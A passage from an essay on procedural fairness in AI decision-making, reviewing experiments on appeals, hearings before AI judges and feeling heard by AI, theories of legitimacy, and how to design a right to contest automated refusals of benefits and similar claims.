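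Job seekers might also want an appeal simply because it gives them another chance at the job. Someone the system correctly rejected can still hope that a human reviewer will be more generous, regardless of how many qualified people the system wrongly rejects. The value of an appeal would then still be instrumental, but it would come from the chance of a favourable outcome rather than from accuracy.

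Finally, people comparing two lists of six features may just count the advantages of each. Almost all the participants noticed that the error rate varied, but noticing it is easier than working out how it affects the usefulness of an appeal. A human who decides after seeing the AI's suggestions can look at the applications the AI would reject, whereas a human who chooses among those the AI let through cannot. Participants preferred the first arrangement by only 0.030, and the preference did not grow as errors became more common, which suggests that they didn't think very hard about where mistakes would be caught.

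The design also made procedure look like little burden. The choices were hypothetical, the appeals took no time or effort from applicants, and the survey gave no information about how well the appeals worked. Participants couldn't turn down both systems, and the online panel they came from doesn't represent all American job seekers.

The lowest error rate in the experiment is also higher than the AI system's in the benefits example. If everyone the system pays qualifies, it wrongly refuses about 4 per cent of qualified claimants (2,000 out of 52,000), compared with about 15 per cent for the caseworkers. People might lose interest in appeals somewhere below 10 per cent, although the experiment showed no sign that their interest was starting to fall.

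Even with these limits, the results suggest that an employer or agency cannot make people content without an appeal just by making its system more accurate. But people's choices are less useful for working out what a good system looks like. Adding up the effects suggests that people would usually prefer a system that wrongly rejects 30 per cent of qualified applicants, but has a human decision and an appeal, to one that wrongly rejects 10 per cent and has neither. If the stated error rates already include any corrections, choosing the first system would triple the number of qualified people who are wrongly rejected.

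The participants also rated, from 1 to 5, whether an employer has the right to use AI to make hiring decisions. The average was 2.85, just below the midpoint, while their average intention to apply to such employers was 3.24. About 8 per cent doubted the employer's right but meant to apply anyway. This gap should be larger for a benefits agency, because a disabled claimant can't apply to a different one. The number of people who submit to a system is therefore weak evidence of whether they think it legitimate.

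### Contesting a decision and having someone check it

An earlier vignette experiment also found that people value a chance to challenge an AI decision, but it found no benefit from human oversight. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people about Kim, a fictional bank customer whose loan application an algorithm had rejected. Versions of the story differed in whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked the algorithm's low-confidence decisions, and whether Kim could contest the result.

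Participants thought the procedure was fairer when Kim could contest the decision. It made no detectable difference whether Kim could send the same decision-maker new information or ask a new human reviewer to decide again. The researchers found moderate statistical evidence that the employee's checks did not affect how fair the procedure seemed. In an unplanned analysis, the checks made the process seem slightly less consistent and more biased.

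Most of the benefit of contestation came from a single question, which asked whether the procedure allowed decisions to be corrected. In the hiring experiment, people wanted an appeal just as much when there was less to correct. The two findings are compatible if people expect any fair procedure to allow correction, even when it is unlikely to be needed. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal listed correctability as a standard for fair procedures in 1980, alongside consistency, accuracy and freedom from bias.

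Participants also rated how much voice Kim had, from −3 to 3. The average was −1.84 when Kim couldn't contest the decision, −0.81 when Kim could object and add information, and −0.65 when Kim could have a new reviewer. Appeals raised the ratings, but participants still generally thought Kim had little say. Kim could object only after the bank had decided, and many participants wrote that they wanted Kim to be able to discuss the case with a person. If an agency offers appeals but no earlier chance to speak, claimants may consider its procedure fairer but still feel unheard.

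It's not obvious why having a human involved mattered so much to the job seekers and not at all to the people reading about Kim. The human's role was probably important, since a human made the final decision in the hiring experiment, whereas the bank employee only looked at cases the algorithm was unsure about, and Kim's might not have been one of them. The format may also have contributed, because the job seekers compared systems side by side, which draws attention to whatever one of them lacks, while the people reading about Kim each saw only one bank. Those readers were also judging what happened to somebody else.

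### A hearing before a machine

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) describes two vignette experiments in which an AI judge held the hearing itself. The first, in September 2020, had 1,710 American participants, and the second, in March 2021, had 5,086. Both took place before most people had talked to a capable AI system. Neither experiment tested whether it matters who listens. In both, a claimant who wanted a human to hear her could often get that through the appeal.

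The participants read about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, depending on the version. He lost in every version. Either a human or an algorithm decided his case, with or without a hearing. At the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. The decision was also either easy or impossible for an outsider to follow.

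In the second experiment, which used only the bail case, participants rated the algorithm 0.58 points less fair than the human on a seven-point scale. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points overall, about 0.36 for the human judge and 0.23 for the algorithm, but the difference between those two increases could be due to chance. So participants saw some value in a hearing before a machine. The results were similar in the first experiment, where the gap between human and machine was about the same whether John stood to lose a refund or ten years of his life.

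A hearing makes both human and algorithmic judges seem fairer, so it doesn't close that gap if both hold one. It narrows the gap when only the algorithm holds one. The estimates from the second experiment imply that an algorithm that hears John is about 0.29 points behind a human who doesn't, compared with 0.52 points if neither hears him. When the algorithm held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand, and the human did neither, the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". The comparison is realistic for a benefits agency whose caseworkers refuse people on paperwork alone, since a program could probably hear 50,000 claimants far more cheaply than its staff could.

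Chen and colleagues then estimated how much of the remaining gap each of four beliefs accounted for: that John had a chance to voice his arguments, that the judge understood his perspective, that the judge considered all the relevant facts, and that the judge was usually right.

| Belief | Share of the fairness gap it explained |
|---|---|
| John had a chance to voice his arguments | 2.0% |
| The judge understood his perspective | 12.0% |
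| The judge considered all the relevant facts | 27.3% |
| The judge was usually right | 29.3% |

The share for voice was tiny because people thought John had about as much chance to speak before the algorithm as before the human. Their doubts were about what the algorithm would do with his words. Voice still mattered, since the hearing clearly raised ratings.

Chen and colleagues treat thoroughness and accuracy as "hard" factors, unlike distinctively human qualities such as understanding, and suggest that the gap between humans and machines may shrink as machines improve. That is plausible for accuracy. But thoroughness is less clearly separate from being heard, because Tyler found that voice helps only if people believe the authority considered their views.

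These percentages are also less reliable than the effect of the hearing. The researchers randomly chose who read about a hearing, but they couldn't randomly assign beliefs, and anyone who disliked the algorithm may have rated it lower on every question.

Participants thought the algorithm was wrong more often than the human, even though the bail vignette described both as able to predict "to a very high degree of accuracy" whether John would flee or reoffend. So an agency that publishes a low error rate can't assume that claimants will believe it.

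### Is accuracy the real worry?

Another vignette study suggests that people may not accept machines even if they think them accurate. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans about predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants read about one of four ways of dividing the work between people and machines, and rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7.

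| Who decides | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who always does a separate analysis as well as using the machine's | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human who usually relies on the machine's analysis | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The machine alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People thought the machine was about as accurate as the human but still considered it less fair. Adjusting for perceived accuracy hardly changed how much less fair they rated decisions left entirely to a machine, though perceived accuracy explained much of their preference for the human who used the machine carefully. In the study of robot judges, by contrast, doubts about accuracy were one of the main reasons people rated the machine as less fair. The vignettes may account for some of the difference. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach told participants that no human could override the machine, which may have drawn attention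 to having no one to appeal to.

People also rated the human who usually relied on the machine about as fair as the one who worked alone. This might encourage an agency to keep an official who signs whatever the system produces. But Michigan's unemployment agency had to reverse many fraud findings that had gone to an investigator, so involving a human can reassure people without protecting them very well.

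None of the four arrangements gave the people affected a chance to speak, so the study is evidence about human oversight. The penalty for a machine in sole charge may well have been smaller if the machine had first taken statements from the people affected.

### Reasons that fit the person

An authority can also show that it considered someone's case by explaining how their circumstances affected its decision. The explanation comes after the decision and gives the person no voice, but it might ease the suspicion that nobody looked at the facts.

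*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested this with 4,250 people in Germany. Participants rated imaginary official decisions about a refugee who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student who had applied for a master's degree. A human had signed some of the decision letters, and others stated that the decision was fully automated.

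Some letters gave no reasons, some stated only that the authority had applied the relevant regulations, and others gave the general criteria. The rest explained how the criteria applied to the person. For example, one told the mother that the daycare centres she had chosen were full, and another that she might have got a place if she had considered centres further from home.

People rated automated decisions at least 0.47 points less fair than human decisions on a seven-point scale when the letter gave no reasons or only general ones. When the reasons fitted the person, the gap fell to about 0.2 points. It almost disappeared in the student's case but remained noticeable in the mother's. Individual reasons made human decisions seem fairer too, but they raised ratings of automated decisions more, by over a point compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

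That increase is several times the effect of a hearing in the experiments about John Smith. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the countries, decisions and questions differed. Still, an agency with a limited budget might improve perceived fairness more by writing better refusal letters than by adding a hearing and keeping the same form letter.

Merely stating that the authority had followed the applicable regulations raised fairness ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, even though this gave the applicant no useful information. The mother who learns that her chosen centres were full can at least check whether that's true. People can therefore see a decision as fairer without being any better able to understand or challenge it.

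### Feeling heard by an AI

A claimant may also want the listener to understand how she feels. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports an experiment and a follow-up study that separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who the recipient thought had written it. Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, and the AI was better at detecting emotions. But people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI.

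The messages were real, unlike John Smith's imaginary hearings, but the AI had no power to decide anything about the people who received them. The finding therefore concerns one part of a hearing, the sense of being understood. It suggests that the main obstacle isn't the quality of the AI's replies. People may want attention from someone who can care about them, which better wording wouldn't provide. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people perceive AI as unable to care, and that earlier studies have reached different conclusions about whether social contact with it is fulfilling.

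An agency could exploit the finding by hiding that a machine wrote its replies, but claimants who found out would have good reason to feel cheated. It could also use a sympathetic chatbot unconnected to the system that decides claims. A claimant might then feel understood although nothing she said had reached her file, a situation Arnstein would have put on the therapy rung of her ladder.

Some people may prefer a machine because it doesn't react as a person would. In *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues ran three scenario studies on whether employees would make suggestions to a boss or raise concerns. Participants were more willing to speak up to an algorithmic boss than to a human one about cognitive tasks, but not about emotional ones. They thought the algorithm was fairer, which seemed to make speaking up feel safer. The researchers had expected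 this partly because employees don't have to worry about embarrassing an algorithm or getting a reputation as a complainer.

A claimant differs from an employee with a suggestion because she is asking for something for herself. But she might still find it easier to tell a machine about incontinence or a suicide attempt. If so, a hearing before a machine could sometimes bring out facts that a caseworker would not learn, even if the claimant would feel better understood by the caseworker.

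### A decision that affected people

Almost all of this evidence comes from people imagining decisions. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with real ones, though the stakes were low. In 39 courses at a German university, students entered their preferences for presentation or project topics. Lecturers told some classes that an AI would allocate the topics and others that they would do it themselves. The same simple matching algorithm, which wasn't AI, made every allocation. Lecturers who said they were allocating the topics themselves paused for two or three minutes to make this believable.

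The 329 students in the analysis rated the allocation of topics about equally fair however it was labelled. The data were about five times as likely if the label made no difference as if it did. Telling students explicitly that the process was fair didn't raise their ratings either. Students who got a topic they liked gave higher ratings for fairness, trust and satisfaction.

The experiment is limited evidence that people stop worrying about AI once a decision is real, because students in both groups had a voice, in the sense that they all entered preferences that visibly shaped the result. It didn't test how they would have reacted to an AI that allocated topics from their past grades without asking them. The task was also mechanical, and a disappointing presentation topic is easier to accept than the loss of a disability benefit.

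The students rated the process and how favourable their topic was in the same survey, so a student annoyed about the allocation could have marked down both. The strong connection between the two ratings still agrees with the Swedish experiments in which people cared much more about winning than about how the decision was made.

### An AI arbitrator

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The system summarizes each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can confirm or correct the summary before the system drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and issues the award.

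People who speak at an ordinary hearing often may not know whether the judge understood them. Having the parties check a summary of their case addresses this problem. If an agency's AI system had to summarise each claim for the claimant before deciding it, a woman whose medical examination fell in an unusually good month could see that the system had treated the examination as typical, and she could correct it. Her correction might prevent a wrongful refusal, and it would give her some evidence that her words had reached the decision-maker.

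But a system that summarizes a case correctly may still give a fact the wrong weight. To find out whether the good month affected the decision, the claimant would have to compare the summary with the reasons given for it. Unlike her, the parties to a construction dispute agreed to use the AI arbitrator, so they had some control over who would decide, and they know that a person will review the result. Their satisfaction with the process would therefore be weak evidence that people accept a hearing from a machine that someone else chose for them and that decides without human review.

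## Whether feeling fairly treated makes a decision legitimate

If all 50,000 people whom the agency's AI system refuses felt fairly treated, the system would have high perceived legitimacy, but the agency might still not be entitled to decide their claims without hearing them. Psychologists often acknowledge this distinction between perceived legitimacy and entitlement. Tom Tyler's research suggests that fair treatment makes people more willing to defer to authorities, but as MacCoun notes, Tyler wrote that his model doesn't cover whether they should.

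### Belief and entitlement

The quickest way to connect feeling fairly treated with legitimacy is to define legitimacy as a kind of belief. The sociologist Max Weber and many later social scientists treat an authority as legitimate if the people under it believe that it is. Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy*, objects that a claim about a state's legitimacy is about the state and its rights, not about its subjects. His more serious objection is that Weber's definition would let a state make itself legitimate by indoctrinating people. A legitimate state can also be unpopular, for instance because someone has deceived its citizens about it.

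In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) argues that power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, beliefs shared by the powerful and their subordinates can justify those rules, and the subordinates have shown consent through actions such as voting. Power can meet or fail these conditions without people noticing. For example, Beetham thought British elections were losing legitimacy as the results diverged from the votes cast, even before the public acknowledged the problem.

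Robodebt had some legitimacy by Weber's definition, because many recipients presumably assumed at first that their debts were lawful. It had very little by Beetham's, because it broke the rule that entitlement depended on fortnightly earnings and went against the belief, presumably shared by officials and recipients, that people should repay only what they owed.

Buchanan (2002) argues in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* that a government is legitimate if it is morally justified in wielding political power, whether or not the public believes it is legitimate. Where democratic authorisation is possible, he holds that only a democratic government can be legitimate. An agency that answers to an elected legislature might meet this standard without hearing any claimants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Buchanan among those who define legitimacy as minimal justice, a definition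 that leaves open whether minimal justice includes a hearing.

### Keeping people's cooperation

Feeling fairly treated could still matter indirectly, because authorities work badly when people reject them. Some American federal courts sent civil disputes to mandatory arbitration but let people reject the award and ask for a trial. MacCoun describes a study of such cases in nine states. Acceptance of the award was more strongly associated with how fair people thought the procedure was (0.47 on a standardised scale) than with the size of the award (0.20). These are associations, though, and the Swedish experiments that varied the procedure found much smaller effects on acceptance.

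Buchanan agrees that governing is easier when people treat the government's word as a reason to comply, but he knew of no evidence that effective government depends on it. Fair procedures aren't the only way to win cooperation. *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012) compares a criminal justice system's reputation for fair procedure with its moral credibility, or reputation for just results. Both help control crime, but the article recommends putting moral credibility first in the uncommon cases where a system can effectively pursue only one.

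This argument shows that voice is useful to an authority, but not that the authority owes it to anyone. If an advertising campaign won as much cooperation for less money, the authority would have no reason to hold hearings. The argument also depends on how much the authority needs from people. The police need witnesses, and a tax office needs honest returns, but an agency can refuse a claim by not paying it. An appeal to stability therefore gives the least protection to people too poor or ill to cause much trouble.

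### What it means to be ignored

A second argument starts from the group-value account, according to which people take their treatment as a sign of their standing. Tyler and Meares (2014) make the same claim about legal authorities. The claim is psychological, but it supports a duty to ask people before deciding about them if we add that treating people with contempt is wrong. If deciding about someone without asking her expresses contempt, and officials know this, they wrong her by not asking.

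This partly answers Dworkin's complaint that people who call it an insult to decide someone's case without hearing her assume the right to be heard that they need to prove. Customs can create rights. For example, pushing in front of someone wrongs her where people customarily queue, but may not where nobody does.

It also makes the duty vary with custom. The rule against contempt is the same everywhere, but societies differ in which acts they see as contemptuous. Voice tends to matter less to people who more readily accept unequal power (those high in "power distance"), so an agency might owe claimants a hearing in one country but not in another.

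That follows only if contempt is the sole reason for holding hearings. Cultural differences may change what counts as an insult, but the other reasons still largely apply. A woman wrongly refused has to live with the mistake in Mexico as much as in the United States, so Solum's argument about accepting wrong decisions covers both cases. Both women can explain themselves, and Waldron thinks respect requires officials to recognise that. And a custom of not asking doesn't help the agency learn how long either of them can stand.

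Officials are also unreliable sources on their country's customs, since they save time and money if nobody expects a hearing. They may even be able to change how people interpret the lack of one. An agency could announce that it decides cases from records alone to spare sick people a tiring interview. If people believed this, they would stop taking the lack of a hearing as contempt, and on this argument the duty to offer one would lapse. That seems acceptable if the announcement is true, but not if the agency made it up to save money.

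### Judgments as evidence

People's reactions might also be evidence about what is right. Philosophers often test moral theories against what Rawls called considered judgments, the ones people make when they are calm and well informed, and have nothing to gain from the answer. If most people's considered judgments favour giving a voice to those affected, anyone who thinks voice has no value of its own needs to explain why those judgments are mistaken.

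Some of the evidence comes from people who gave up time to be heard. In the 1980s New Jersey required non-binding arbitration for car-accident cases worth up to $15,000, hoping to resolve them faster, but the programme slowed them down. MacCoun reports that the private settlement rate fell from 92 to 45 per cent as people went to arbitration hearings instead. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story above winning or keeping costs down.

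People sometimes want things they wouldn't endorse on reflection. In research by Tyler, Huo and Lind that MacCoun describes, people choosing a procedure in advance cared mainly about getting the best outcome, while people who already knew the outcome judged the procedure by how it had treated them. Those who knew the outcome may have been consoling themselves for results they could no longer change, and those choosing in advance may have overestimated their own selfishness, as Americans tend to do. It isn't obvious which group's judgment deserves more weight.

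People who hold a considered judgment should also still hold it after learning what caused it. The students who spoke too late to change their work goal pass this test fairly well, because the experimenters had told them that the goal was final. The false hopes of winning that Hildreth and colleagues found were barely related to fairness ratings, so correcting those hopes might not change the ratings much either. A more direct test would be to explain the research to participants and then ask whether they still thought the hearing mattered.

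I think this is the most promising of the three arguments, but it supports only a modest conclusion. People who rate a procedure with voice as somewhat fairer than one without it may well think both are legitimate. To find out, researchers would have to ask them separately whether an authority may decide without any hearing.

### When a hearing only soothes

Ronald Cohen warned that employers might use limited participation to win the loyalty of workers whose interests conflict with theirs. He later defined "fabrications of justice" as false beliefs that the beneficiaries of an injustice intentionally instill in its victims (quoted in Fox, 1999, *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice*). MacCoun similarly calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" because people's desire for voice and dignity helps them cooperate despite their disagreements but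 also makes them easier to exploit.

MacCoun describes an American judge who was helping lawyers settle an injury case. The lawyers had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer worried that the client would refuse because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, brought her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the settlement.

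The terms may have been good, and she did get to tell a judge what had happened to her. But the robe and the witness chair could have made her think her testimony might affect the result. Whether the judge manipulated her depends partly on whether she would still have been satisfied if she had known what he was doing. An insurance executive had a plainer motive. He asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make clients' meetings with the company's adjusters more formal so that fewer clients would contest their claims.

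Allan Lind and Kees van den Bos's fairness heuristic theory may explain why this works. People often have to rely on authorities whose motives they can't see, so they treat a fair procedure as a sign of trustworthiness. In experiments, voice had less effect when people already knew whether an authority was trustworthy, or how others had fared. A claimant refused by an AI system may know neither, so polite treatment could sway her most when she is least able to check the decision.

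People aren't always fooled by a procedure that only seems fair, especially at work, as Cohen pointed out. Fox attributes the difference between workplaces and courts to the apparent neutrality of judges, and many people think of software as neutral too.

AI also makes it much cheaper to soothe people. Hearing a claimant used to take another person's time, so being heard was at least weak evidence that somebody took her case seriously. A sympathetic chatbot with no link to the system that decides claims could answer all 50,000 refused claimants at very little cost. Experiments suggest that AI can make people feel heard, but not that a chatbot could reconcile someone to losing the money she lives on.

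Fox acknowledges that the charge of false consciousness can be patronising, because scholars who make it claim to understand other people's situation better than those people do. They can also exaggerate how easily the powerful control what people think. Beetham argues that people judge official messages against their own experience instead of simply absorbing them. He adds that some governments with almost total control of information ended up with citizens who believed nothing they were told.

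MacCoun suggests that researchers can investigate the charge by comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does, without first deciding which outcomes are just. If claimants think their statements reverse one refusal in four, and the true figure is one in 500, their satisfaction probably rests on a mistake. The true figure is easier to find for software than for a caseworker, because the agency can run the same claim with and without the statement.

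The debunking case shows that feeling heard isn't enough to make a decision legitimate. But it gives no reason to think hearings are worthless, and objecting to a sham hearing makes most sense if a real one would have been worthwhile.

### If nobody minded

Suppose the agency stopped hearing claimants and, twenty years later, nobody missed being heard. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought power still needs to be justified when nobody complains, because "people can be drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise", as quoted in *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2013). He also thought a complaint alone doesn't create that need, since anyone with a grievance can make one.

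Williams therefore proposed the Critical Theory Principle. As Aytac (2022) describes it in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, people's acceptance of a justification for power shouldn't be the product of that same power. So it matters why claimants stopped minding. If they gave up because the agency had ignored them for years, their acceptance counts for nothing. It counts for more if independent researchers had shown them that hearings hardly ever corrected a mistake.

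The principle is hard to apply strictly. Beetham argues that no society forms its beliefs independently of its power structures. American courts have presumably taught Americans to expect a day in court, so a strict version might also discount their demand for hearings. Aytac also argues that the principle conflicts with Williams's wider aim of drawing political standards from political life itself. A milder test would be whether claimants still accepted the arrangement after learning how they had come to accept it and discussing the alternatives somewhere the agency couldn't influence them.

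Even acceptance that passed this test would settle only part of the question. The lack of a hearing would no longer be an insult, and most claimants would probably waive a hearing if the agency offered one. But a woman who wanted to correct her file would still have the same reason to do so, and other claimants can't waive her hearing for her. The agency might then owe claimants only the offer of a hearing.

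### What an experiment could change

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that fundamental moral principles don't rest on facts. For example, finding that unheard claimants feel humiliated supports a duty to hear them only if humiliating people is wrong, which an experiment can't show. Nielsen (2012) disputes Cohen's view in *Rescuing Political Theory from Fact-Insensitivity*. Even if Cohen is right, facts still help determine what a principle requires of an agency.

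For someone who thinks good outcomes are enough, distress is a bad outcome, so experiments can change the calculation. In the earlier example, hearings for everyone the AI system refused cost $15 million and corrected 1,000 errors, which the agency valued at $10,000 each. That left $5 million unjustified:

($15 million − $10 million) ÷ 50,000 = $100

The hearings would therefore be worth their cost if being heard were worth at least $100 to the average refused claimant, apart from any benefit of correcting the decision. Psychologists could help to estimate how much being heard is worth to claimants, but they couldn't show that only outcomes matter. A convincing sham would also count as much as a real hearing in this calculation, unless the harm of deceiving people were included.

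Someone who thinks the agency owes people a hearing can use experiments to learn which procedures claimants experience as respectful and whether claimants understand what they give up when they waive a hearing. Solum's argument would still hold if nobody minded being refused without a hearing, because it depends on who has to live with the agency's mistakes. But it would be weaker if well-informed people, on reflection, would give up participation for a small gain in accuracy, since Solum thinks a rational person might insist on both.

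For someone who values voice as a check on outcomes, the useful experiments measure what people disclose and whether that information corrects mistakes. On this view, feeling fairly treated matters less and can do harm. If claimants who were wrongly refused feel so well treated by an AI system that they don't appeal, the agency will receive fewer complaints and may conclude that it is making fewer mistakes.

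## Designing the right to contest an AI decision

An agency can learn about its mistakes from appeals only if people appeal, and most people don't. Suppose the benefits agency lets people request a review when its AI system refuses their claims. The number of errors the agency corrects then depends on how many of the 2,000 wrongly refused claimants appeal and how many of those win.

| Share who appeal | Share of those who win | Errors corrected | Share of the 2,000 errors |
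|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 120 | 6% |
| 50% | 60% | 600 | 30% |
| 10% | 20%, because reviewers defer to the system | 40 | 2% |
| 50% | 20%, because reviewers defer to the system | 200 | 10% |

Poor reviewers who hear appeals from half of these 2,000 claimants correct more errors than good reviewers who hear from a tenth. Even if every claimant appealed to the good reviewers, 800 would still lose.

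Both appeal rates in the table have real counterparts in Medicare Advantage, the privately run branch of America's public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers require doctors to get some treatments approved in advance. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Appeal rates varied from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS. In 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage + prior authorizations*, the average appeal rate was 10 per cent, but Cigna's was 50.4 per cent.

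About 380,000 appeals succeeded in 2024, while 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that 80 per cent of the unchallenged refusals were wrong too. But if even 20 per cent of them would have been overturned on appeal, that is another 730,000, nearly twice the number that were overturned. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures don't separate those decisions from the rest.

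The benefits agency should expect a far lower success rate than Medicare's, because 96 per cent of its refusals are correct and many correctly refused claimants will appeal. If a tenth of the 50,000 refused claimants appeal, only 200 of the 5,000 appeals will come from people the agency wrongly refused. If 120 of those win and nobody else does, the success rate is 2.4 per cent. At $300 per appeal, each correction would cost $12,500, and an official might conclude that appeals are a waste of time.

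The cost per correction stays the same if everyone becomes more likely to appeal, but it falls if only wrongly refused claimants do. If 20 per cent of them appealed and 10 per cent of those rightly refused did, each correction would cost $6,500. The cost therefore depends heavily on whether refused claimants can tell that the agency got their cases wrong.

### Notice and reasons

A claimant first has to know that the agency has refused her, that software was involved and that she can challenge the result. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West of people whose posts social media platforms had removed. Most of the platforms allowed appeals, but 245 respondents hadn't made one. Some didn't know how, and others didn't expect a reply. The 230 who did appeal had trouble with the process.

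How an authority delivers bad news also affects whether people accept it. *Det är inte över förrän det är över*, a Swedish summary by de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson of their 2022 article, describes experiments in which thousands of adults read about the closure of a fictional school. One experiment asked 3,704 people to imagine that their own child went there. They reacted better when the authority announced the closure directly to the parents, when it explained what the closure would achieve, and when parents had a say in how to carry it out. These measures helped whether or not the authority had consulted parents beforehand.

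This is good evidence that what happens after a decision matters to people, but it isn't evidence about appeals, because the parents later had a say only in things like school transport and could not get the school reopened. A benefits agency could copy all three measures and make its refusals easier to accept without correcting any wrong ones.

Some people understand a notice but don't dare to act on it. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* examines how marginalised people in the United States and India apply for public services and appeal refusals. They needed to know why they had been refused, but an explanation wasn't enough to let them challenge the decision, because some feared the consequences and others had no access to legal knowledge. A claimant who depends on the agency for her rent may reasonably worry about annoying it. Better wording in the notice won't remove that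 worry, but an independent adviser might.

The agency also has to give the right kind of reasons. Suppose it tells a claimant that she would have qualified if her doctor had recorded pain on ten more days. If the doctor's record is accurate, this tells her how to get a different result next time, which researchers call recourse. If the record is wrong, she needs a way to say so. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes people seeking recourse, who accept the decision as correct, from people contesting it, who think it is mistaken. Computer scientists have worked much more on recourse, so an agency that borrows their tools may end up telling people how to qualify when they already do.

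Reasons are also hard to use without the evidence behind them. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists explanation without evidence as one of five ways contestation fails, separate from giving no reasons at all. A claimant might learn that a medical report showed she could stand for six hours but have no right to see the report, which would leave her without the evidence she needs to dispute that finding.

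An AI-assisted decision can be harder to contest when an official makes the final choice. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the claimant then needs to understand how the official used the machine's recommendation as well as how the machine reached it. An explanation of the software alone would leave out the official's decision to follow the recommendation.

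Most proposals for contestable AI come from theory. Australia's AI ethics framework, for example, includes contestability among its principles, and Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed responses to that framework in *Conceptualising Contestability* to work out what contestability might involve. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) instead interviewed people who might face such a system. They asked 21 people who had rented out their homes to imagine that software designed for Amsterdam had flagged them for letting illegally to tourists.

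Besides a better letter, the interviewees wanted to talk the information through with officials or outside advisers, get help in making a challenge, know who was responsible for what, and have support from other people in the same position. Amsterdam had not put the system into use, so nobody in the study had a real penalty to contest, and 21 interviews are too few to show how common each wish is. But the findings fit the appeal figures fairly well, since patients who want to challenge an insurer often have a doctor to help them, and most still don't appeal.

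### Correcting the record before the refusal

The agency could show claimants the facts it holds and ask for corrections before it decides. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 wrongful refusals result from factual errors that claimants could correct, and 40 per cent of those claimants do so. The agency would avoid 400 wrongful refusals. If claimants appealed a tenth of the remaining 1,600 and won 60 per cent of those appeals, another 96 would be corrected.

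Nobody knows whether 40 per cent is realistic, but there are reasons to think that early correction would do more good than appeals. It is easier for claimants, who only have to check a list instead of accusing an agency of a mistake. Lyons, Velloso and Miller suggest that letting people check and correct a system's information could reduce later challenges. Claimants may also find it fairer, as the students who were given a work goal did when they had an early say.

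The Medicare figures may support the same conclusion. KFF notes that a successful appeal might mean the insurer should have approved the request, or that the first request lacked the right documents. If missing documents are common, an insurer could ask for them before refusing and spare the patient an appeal. The published figures don't show how often documents are missing.

An early check fails if the agency treats a claimant's silence as agreement, much as Michigan's unemployment agency treated silence as a sign of fraud. If a claimant doesn't respond, the agency should decide her case on the evidence it has, and she should keep her right to a later review.

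Some checks before a refusal don't involve the claimant. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes software that examines each rejection and calculates whether the applicant would have advanced if stand-ins for traits such as race or sex hadn't lowered the score. It can send suspect rejections to a person before they become final. This would help applicants who would never have complained and could give the others a specific ground for complaint. But the software looks for only one kind of error. It can't detect that a medical examination fell in an unusually good month for the claimant, because that fact isn't in the file.

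The agency must also decide how much a claimant has to show to get her case reviewed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* distinguishes the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision, and recommends the lower standard for contestation. Under this standard, a claimant needs to show only a serious possibility of error. She could say that her examination was untypical and name a doctor who knows her, and the reviewer would then have to ask the doctor. Under the higher standard, she would first need a letter from the doctor, which she might not be able to afford. Robodebt recipients without old payslips had the same problem.

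The lower standard lets in more weak appeals. If a full review takes $300 of a reviewer's time, an agency could first give each appeal a short, cheap check and fully review only those that raise a serious possibility of error. Without that first check, the agency may be tempted to demand proof before it accepts an appeal.

### A reviewer who can disagree

People generally want a human to review an algorithm's decision, but they may care more about the type of review and its speed. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues in which both mattered more to rejected borrowers than who the reviewer was.

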